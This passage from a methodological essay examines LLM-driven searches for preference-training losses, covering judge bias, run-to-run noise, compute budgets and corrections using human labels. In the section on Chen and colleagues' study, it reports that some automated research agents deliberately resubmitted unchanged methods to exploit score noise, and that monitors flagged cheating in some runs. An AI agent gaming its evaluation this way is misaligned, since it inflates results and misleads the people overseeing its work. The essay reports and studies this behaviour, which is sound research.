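EvoRank concludes that better ranking losses offer gains too small to detect with any evaluation fast enough to use in a loop. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one dataset from 2013 and one kind of model. The robot results show that the choice of loss can matter a great deal when existing losses handle the data badly, as they did when 30% of the preferences were flipped. The 2024 search seems closer to EvoRank's first campaign, since Tang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the loss's shape gains little on ordinary preference data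 once β is tuned.

### An exact score for a different task

The robot study also tried its discovered losses on language models, and the most flexible ones did badly. The study's simplified formula for one of these includes 1.7Δ + 0.33Δ² + 0.36Δ³, where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred item minus that of the other. Training raises this sum, and its gradient with respect to Δ is about 130 times as large at Δ = 20 as at Δ = 1, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks as Δ grows. In the simulator, log-probabilities lay between −14 and −8, so Δ never went above 6, but it can be far larger for long answers. The researchers suspect that a loss that keeps pushing Δ up is safe when the recorded runs cover most situations the robot will meet, but leads to over-optimisation when the data cover only a tiny share of possible answers.

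They therefore wrote a new loss by hand, TA-MPO, based on two lessons from the simulator. It continues to push pairs that the model already orders correctly, and it includes a term for imitating the preferred answers. Training starts with imitation and gradually switches to preferences. They tested three schedules for the switch on three combinations of language model and dataset. On AlpacaEval, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the answers against GPT-4's. The table averages the simulator reward over four datasets and the win rates over the three combinations.

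| Loss | Simulator reward | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA-MPO, steady switch | 2,846 | 35.1 | 28.5 |
| TA-MPO, gradual start | 3,036 | 32.6 | 26.8 |
| TA-MPO, late and sharp switch | 2,564 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 2,724 | 33.8 | 31.1 |

The simulator and the judge rank the three schedules in opposite orders, both on average and for every dataset and every language-model combination separately. A researcher who trusted the simulator would have picked the gradual start, which scored worst on language models. At least one of the two scores is a poor guide to the quality of language models, but this result doesn't show which, since the judge may have its own biases.

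The judge's length bias also affects the final test. The late and sharp schedule beats DPO by 5.0 points on the raw win rate but by only 0.1 on the length-controlled one. With length control, it wins on two of the three combinations by about one point each and loses on the other by 1.9. The paper calls the improvement over existing methods significant, but the length-controlled results don't support that for DPO.

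### A partly judged search

Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce one fault in a small language model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. They optimised a combined score over three to five benchmarks, a geometric mean that falls to zero if any one benchmark does not improve. A hidden benchmark measured whether the improvement carried over.

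The top method for each fault beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. If the methods had no real effect there, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. So the gains are real, though beating an untrained model is easy and doesn't show that the winner was the best candidate. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

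The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose from the leading methods, then tested their choice with Petri, a tool that stages long adversarial conversations. Petri's results weren't used to make that choice, so luck in the selection couldn't have inflated them. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length.

Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap in deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues caution that the automated researchers' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also note that the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the scores would need a standard deviation of about 25 points for picking the best of 150 to add 65 points.

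Some agents also exploited the noise on purpose by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. This was one of the three main kinds of cheating that monitors found. The monitors flagged 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating of any kind, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

### Which faults go away

Without a judge, a search can't reward longer answers, headings or flattery just because a judge scores them higher. Inconsistent grading no longer adds noise to the score, and a provider can't change the score by updating the judge.

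A fixed rule can still measure the wrong thing. In the GRPO search, the winner led by 4.6 points, and 4.5 of those came from the three benchmarks that allow 32 attempts per problem. A training method that makes answers more varied can raise such a score without making any single answer more likely to be right. On the three benchmarks that allow one attempt, the winner and GRPO were nearly equal. The robot's reward was exact, but it ranked schedules in the wrong order for the AlpacaEval test.

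A held-out test can establish more when the score is exact. New hotel queries fully revealed which of EvoRank's winners had been lucky, because clicks and bookings don't carry a judge's preferences from one set of queries to the next. GPT-4 judged both of DBAQL's tests, so its preferences could carry over. An exact score still leaves noise from training runs and test questions, and the best-scoring candidate may still have been lucky. The gains in EvoRank's first campaign disappeared on new data although no judge took part, so DBAQL's fall on AlpacaEval isn't evidence of judge bias by itself.

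## How can a loop be run so that its gains hold?

More training runs reduce noise and help identify losses that won by chance, however the score is produced. They don't reduce a judge's bias. Addressing that bias requires another judge, a test that needs no judge, or some human labels. This section covers training runs first. The compute estimates assume the set-up of Lu and colleagues, in which one run takes about half an hour on eight processors, and the calculations use the rough noise estimate of 0.09 points on MT-Bench.

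### Repeating the baseline

Before any search, a team should train DPO ten times with different seeds and grade each model, which takes five hours. The standard deviation of the ten scores is the noise floor. With ten runs, its 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, compared with about 0.5 to 6 times with three runs. The team should also check that the ten models differ, because in Li's first experiments changing the seed produced the same model every time.

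The average of the ten is a fairer target than one score. The 2024 prompt gave GPT-4 only one DPO score, 7.8875, which was the highest of the three, so a loss that matched a typical DPO run looked like a failure.

The team can then have one of the ten models answer the questions several more times, and have the judge regrade the same answers. If the scores vary about as much as they did between training runs, most of the noise comes from the answers and verdicts, and the team can reduce it without further training by collecting several answers per question. If the scores barely vary, only more training runs will help.

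Sometimes the right decision at this point is not to search. If established losses such as SLiC and IPO, trained a few times each, differ from DPO by no more than the noise, a new loss of the same kind probably will too. EvoRank made a similar check before its second campaign.

### Single runs for the search, new runs for the leaders

The search can use as little compute as it did in 2024. Training a hundred candidates once each takes about 50 hours, and that is enough to reject broken losses and find the ones worth testing further. The team then trains each of the top ten five more times, which adds 25 hours. It should rank them on the new scores alone, because the score that put a loss in the top ten is probably too high.

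Those 25 hours improve the result far more than a longer search would. The table shows the chosen loss's true lead over the average candidate, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.05 for the candidates' true quality and 0.09 for the noise. The truly best of a hundred such candidates leads by about 0.125.

| How the team chooses | Hours on eight processors | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| Top score of 100 candidates | 50 | 0.061 |
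| Top score of 150 candidates | 75 | 0.064 |
| 100 candidates, then five new runs for each of the top ten | 75 | about 0.09 |
| 50 candidates, then five new runs for each of the top ten | 50 | about 0.085 |

Even with no extra compute, a team does better to test half as many losses and use the saved compute to retrain the top scorers. It should also grade the retrained models on new questions, because a loss that happens to suit the 80 MT-Bench questions will still suit them after any amount of retraining.

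Averaging five runs reduces the noise to 0.04, but the best of ten equally good losses would still score about 0.06 above its true quality.

### Freezing the choice

DPO and the winning loss may work best at different values of β, so β needs tuning for each before the final test. Tang and colleagues found little difference between losses once each had its own best β. In EvoRank, the tuned baseline beat every objective from the first search. Testing five values of β for each loss, with three runs each, takes 15 hours.

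The team then writes down the exact code of the loss, the training settings, the judge version and the one measure that will decide the result, and changes none of them. In 2024, by contrast, Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP only after the tests. Committing in advance takes no compute, but the chosen loss may turn out to be unremarkable, like PADLL, leaving the team with a less interesting result to report.

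### One test, with enough runs

The final test compares new runs of the winner with new runs of DPO on tasks that played no part in the search. If a single run has a standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a variance of 2σ²/n. To detect a true lead δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

runs per loss ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

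Detecting a lead of 0.09 with noise of 0.09 therefore takes about 16 runs per loss, or 16 hours for both losses. It would take five or six runs per loss if the noise were 0.05 and about 50 if it were 0.16, which is another reason to measure the noise first. The true lead is probably smaller than the lead in the published scores. After shrinkage, the best estimate of DBAQL's score was 0.04 above the average of the three DPO scores. Detecting a lead that small would take about 80 runs per loss, or 80 hours for both, which is longer than the whole search took.

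More runs can establish a lead only for the tasks in the test. Showing that a small lead holds on questions in general also takes several hundred test questions.

If the loss fails the held-out test, the team can't simply try the runner-up on the same questions, because that would make the test part of the search. The team needs new questions or a method that limits feedback from the test, such as the reusable holdout.

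This budget covers all the steps, including a second final test on summaries, where one run takes an hour and a half on four processors.

| Step | Training runs | Hours on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of DPO | 10 | 5 |
| Search, 100 candidates | 100 | 50 |
| Five new runs for each of the top ten | 50 | 25 |
| Tuning β for the winner and DPO | 30 | 15 |
| Final test on new questions, 16 runs per loss | 32 | 16 |
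| Final test on summaries, 16 runs per loss | 32 | 24 |
| Total | 254 | 135 |

The total is 1,080 processor-hours, 2.7 times the amount used by the search alone. Sixteen runs may be too many or too few for the summaries, because nobody has published how much results vary between runs on that task.

Reporting answer lengths is the easiest step, since a program can count the words in existing answers. A report should give the average length for the winner and for DPO next to the raw and length-controlled scores, as Sun's did. Headings, lists and bold type are just as easy to count.

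### A final judge from another family

A judge still scores every training run in this budget. If the judge in the final test comes from the same family as the judge in the search, as it did in 2024, a bias that helped a loss get selected can also raise its score in the test. A judge from another developer can regrade the stored answers without new training.

The new judge must grade both losses, because its grades aren't comparable with the old judge's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, and that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences. Direct comparisons between the two losses' answers therefore suit a final test better than grades out of ten. Comparing every pair scales badly with many models, but a final test has only two.

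A judge from a second model family can reveal a bias specific to the first family but not one that both share, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. In Soumik's tests, judges from Google, Meta and Anthropic all strongly preferred markdown, so a loss that trained a model to add headings would have won with any of them.

### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges seems a natural next step, but judges tend to be wrong about the same items. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation r, a panel of k judges is worth

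k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured r at 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 of 1,000, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Three judges would already be worth 1.7, so a small panel brings most of the benefit at a third of the cost.

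In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. The paper also gives an example of how a panel can mislead an analyst, in which ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent gave z = 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, but a test that counted each pair once gave z = 1.52.

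*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared juries, which take the median of several judges' grades, with the most accurate single judge on seven sets of graded items. No jury was clearly better on any set. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same items to identify the most accurate one. For a team that doesn't know which judge is best, a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one. But a panel can also be wrong as a whole. On 83 items that a cheap decision model confidently got wrong, the median of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer 82 times.

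In a loss search, a panel of judges also does not reduce the noise from training, so it helps little if repeated DPO runs show that most of the noise comes from training.

### Length control inside the search

Judges' best-known bias, toward longer answers, is the easiest to correct for in the fitness score. The loop could rank losses by their length-controlled win rate against DPO instead of a grade out of ten. On AlpacaEval's instructions, this takes 841 judgments per candidate instead of 160. The rate is unreliable when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. A simpler rule is to reject any loss that makes answers more than, say, 20% longer than DPO's, though this also rejects losses that lengthen answers for good reasons.

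Even a perfect correction for length would leave the judge's other biases in place, and selection would then favour them slightly more. Suppose that the hundred candidates vary independently in true quality, in their gain from the judge's length bias and in their gain from its formatting bias, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise is 0.09, as before.

| Part of the winner's lead over the average candidate | No correction | Length bias removed |
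|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Length bias | 0.050 | 0 |
| Formatting bias | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Luck | 0.163 | 0.178 |

The winner is slightly better than before, but more of its score comes from headings and bold type. The shift could be larger with real losses, because a proposer that is no longer rewarded for length may start to explore whatever still raises the score. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, controlling length likewise left models other ways to exploit the judge. Given the table, it seems better to correct for several biases at once, or at least to count the features that the correction leaves out.

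### Answers that a program can check

A loop can use maths problems, coding tasks or factual questions with known answers to check the judge's choices. The judge ranks the losses, and the loop drops any loss whose model scores clearly below DPO on these tasks. This is useful because judged scores can rise while world knowledge falls, as happened when Feuer and colleagues trained models with DPO. Wahi also recommends fixed checks that override the judge, although the accompanying judge design is untested.

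A veto has to allow for the variation between seeds in the score it uses. In Li's experiments, DPO's score on 1,319 maths problems varied between seeds by 0.6 to 2.3 points, so a single run can't reliably detect a one-point drop. The veto therefore belongs in the retraining step, where each loss is run five times. Chen and colleagues' combined score was stricter, since it required every benchmark to improve.

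Checkable tasks cover only part of what people want from a chatbot. A model can keep its maths score and still become long-winded or flattering, so the veto can stop a harmful loss but can't confirm that a winning loss leads to better answers.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Only human graders can confirm that people prefer the new answers, but they can't grade all of them. They can grade a small random sample of the answers the judge has graded, to estimate how far the judge errs and in which direction. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

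Suppose that a judge compares a new loss's answers with DPO's on 900 prompts, and people label a random 100 of these pairs. On the other 800, the judge picks the new loss 56% of the time. On the labelled 100, the judge picks the new loss 57 times and people pick it 50 times, and they disagree on 25 pairs. The judge therefore overrates the new loss by about 7 points. The simplest correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses, subtracts this error and gives 56 − 7 = 49%. Its variance is

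p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where p = 0.56 is the judge's win rate on the n = 800 unlabelled pairs, d = 0.25 is the share of the m = 100 labelled pairs on which judge and people disagree, and b = 0.07 is the judge's average error. Almost all of the variance comes from the second term, so more verdicts from the judge would hardly help.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate on the labelled pairs + λ · (judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

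With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In the example, a weight of 0.45 minimises the variance.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula from medical testing instead. It takes the judge's hit rates, the chance of agreeing with people when they prefer the new answer (q₁, here 41 of 50) and when they don't (q₀, here 34 of 50):

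corrected rate = (judge's rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

| Method | Estimated win rate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 800 verdicts alone | 56.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 human labels alone | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| Simple correction | 49.0 | 5.3 |
| PPI++ | 49.5 | 4.4 |
| Lee and colleagues' formula | 48.0 | 9.3 |

A reader of the judge's verdicts would see a clear win, more than three standard errors above 50%. Each correction removes it, but only PPI++ is more precise than the human labels by themselves, and not by much. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge adds. With N pairs in total, m of them labelled, and a correlation ρ between judge and human verdicts, the m labels are worth

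m / (1 − ρ² · (1 − m/N))

labels without a judge. In the example ρ² is 0.26, so 100 labels are worth 129. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth the trouble once ρ² reaches about 0.4, which for yes/no verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and isn't worth it below 0.2. Norman and colleagues' judges had kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, and the judge in the example has 0.50.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their condition implies that a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer must be right at least 85% of the time before their formula can beat the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

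### High agreement is no protection

Arawjo's simulations show that trusting a judge because it agrees strongly with a few human ratings, as researchers often do, can increase the risk of false positives. On numerical grades, the risk was highest when judge and people agreed almost perfectly, probably because a consistent judge with a small bias produces a narrow interval around the wrong number. With yes/no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still gave a false-positive rate of about 37%.

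Bias can also hide a real gain. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses synthetic data, a change to a writing assistant made its answers plainer and shorter and improved their quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's agreement with human ratings was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but the judge rewarded length and rated the new version 0.08 points lower, so a discovery loop would have rejected the change.

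Arawjo advises choosing the labelled items at random, labelling at least 30 per condition, and never using them to adjust the judge's prompt. A judge tuned on the labelled items makes fewer errors on them than on the rest, so the correction comes out too small.

### Why one set of labels can't serve the whole search

Thirty labels for each of a hundred candidates would mean 3,000 labels, mostly for losses that the team will discard. Lee and colleagues' formula allows the team to label DPO's answers once and apply the same correction to every candidate, if the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers.

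*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests a case where the judge's accuracy depends on which model it is grading. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered difficult biology questions, and Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, another Gemma model, was much better at grading Qwen 2.5's answers than Gemma 3's.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) |
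|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts alone | −11.5 |
| Correction shared by both models | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model's own answers | +13.7 |

The shared correction increased the error from 16.3 points to 26.6, and its 95% interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate labels identified the correct leader but overestimated its lead by nearly a factor of three. On maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, the PPI++ interval included the true difference, while the shared correction again showed a false lead.

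The danger is greater in a discovery loop, because the search would favour losses whose bias the shared correction misses. Du and colleagues address a related problem in collecting training data. They estimate the judge's deviations together with human preferences and choose comparisons that distinguish the two. On Chatbot Arena data, this lowered their measure of policy regret by 29.1% compared with a matched design that ignored the judge's deviations when choosing comparisons. For a loss search, a simpler approach is to save the human labels for the final test and use them on direct comparisons between the winning loss and DPO, drawn from all 16 runs of each.

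The number of labels limits how small a difference such a test can detect. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 785 human labels, or about 585 with the judge in the example. Detecting 52% takes about 4,900 labels, or about 3,700 with the judge. A few hundred labels can therefore show that a judge overrates a loss by ten points, but they can't confirm a lead as small as DiscoPOP's.

The correction also takes the human labels as the truth. If raters like longer answers too, the correction keeps that preference in the score.

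### A search that a judge alone can steer

Despite these problems, open-ended answers often can't be scored without a judge. A judge's grade exposed the faulty label-smoothing loss in 2024, and Chen and colleagues' search, which was scored partly by a judge, produced methods that also worked on hidden benchmarks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for judged scores in *Evolution without an Oracle*, where they argue that a language model's verdicts can drive an evolutionary search without any score computed by a program.

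The system first has a language model split a vague instruction into yes/no requirements, such as whether a chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A second model, the small GPT-4.1-nano, writes four solutions. The judge, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met or not and explains what is missing, and the share of requirements met is the fitness score. The better half become parents, which the writing model revises using the judge's comments. The cycle runs for three rounds.

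| Benchmark | Comparison | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements met (DevAI) | 39.9% (GPT-Pilot, a coding agent) | 61.9% |
| Hard instructions followed completely (InfoBench) | 72% (one direct attempt) | 95% |
| Reasoning and other abilities, out of 5 (BiGGen Bench) | 4.28 (one direct attempt) | 4.90 |
| Similarity of charts to a reference, out of 100 (MatPlotBench) | 46.2 (one direct attempt) | 59.9 |

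The InfoBench result is encouraging because the answers didn't get longer. They averaged 2,025 characters before the search and 1,987 after, so the gain can't come from a preference for longer answers. But the comparison is with a single attempt, so part of the gain may come from making several attempts.

The other results are weaker. On the last two benchmarks, the judge that steered the search also gave the final grades, so those scores can't show whether the search exploited the judge's preferences. On DevAI, the best of the four starting solutions met 48.5% of the requirements, so 8.6 points of the 22-point lead over GPT-Pilot existed before any evolution. The share of requirements met rose by 13 points during the search, but the share of software tasks solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, while GPT-Pilot solved 5.5%. These percentages fit a set of 55 tasks, so the fall would be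 a single task and may be chance.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the judge graded consistently. It graded the same charts repeatedly at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and the grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.895, where 1 means identical grades. This doesn't rule out bias, because a biased judge can also be consistent.

Their test of the judge's comments is relevant to loss searches, where GPT-4 received only a numerical score. Without the comments, the chart score fell from 59.9 to 54.3, still above the 46.2 of a single attempt. EvoRank found no measurable benefit from detailed feedback, so the value of comments may depend on how directly they point to a repair. For example, a model can use "The title is missing" to fix a chart, but "The answers are too vague" gives it little help in changing a loss function.

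Splitting the grade into requirements could help a loss search. A team could write five yes/no requirements for each MT-Bench turn and score a model by the share its answers meet, which would leave less room for the judge's general impression. Human raters could also check these faster than they could grade a whole answer, so correction with human labels would be cheaper. But a list of requirements covers only what its writer thought of. A model trained with a new loss could meet more of them while its answers became duller or harder to follow, and the score would not reflect the decline.
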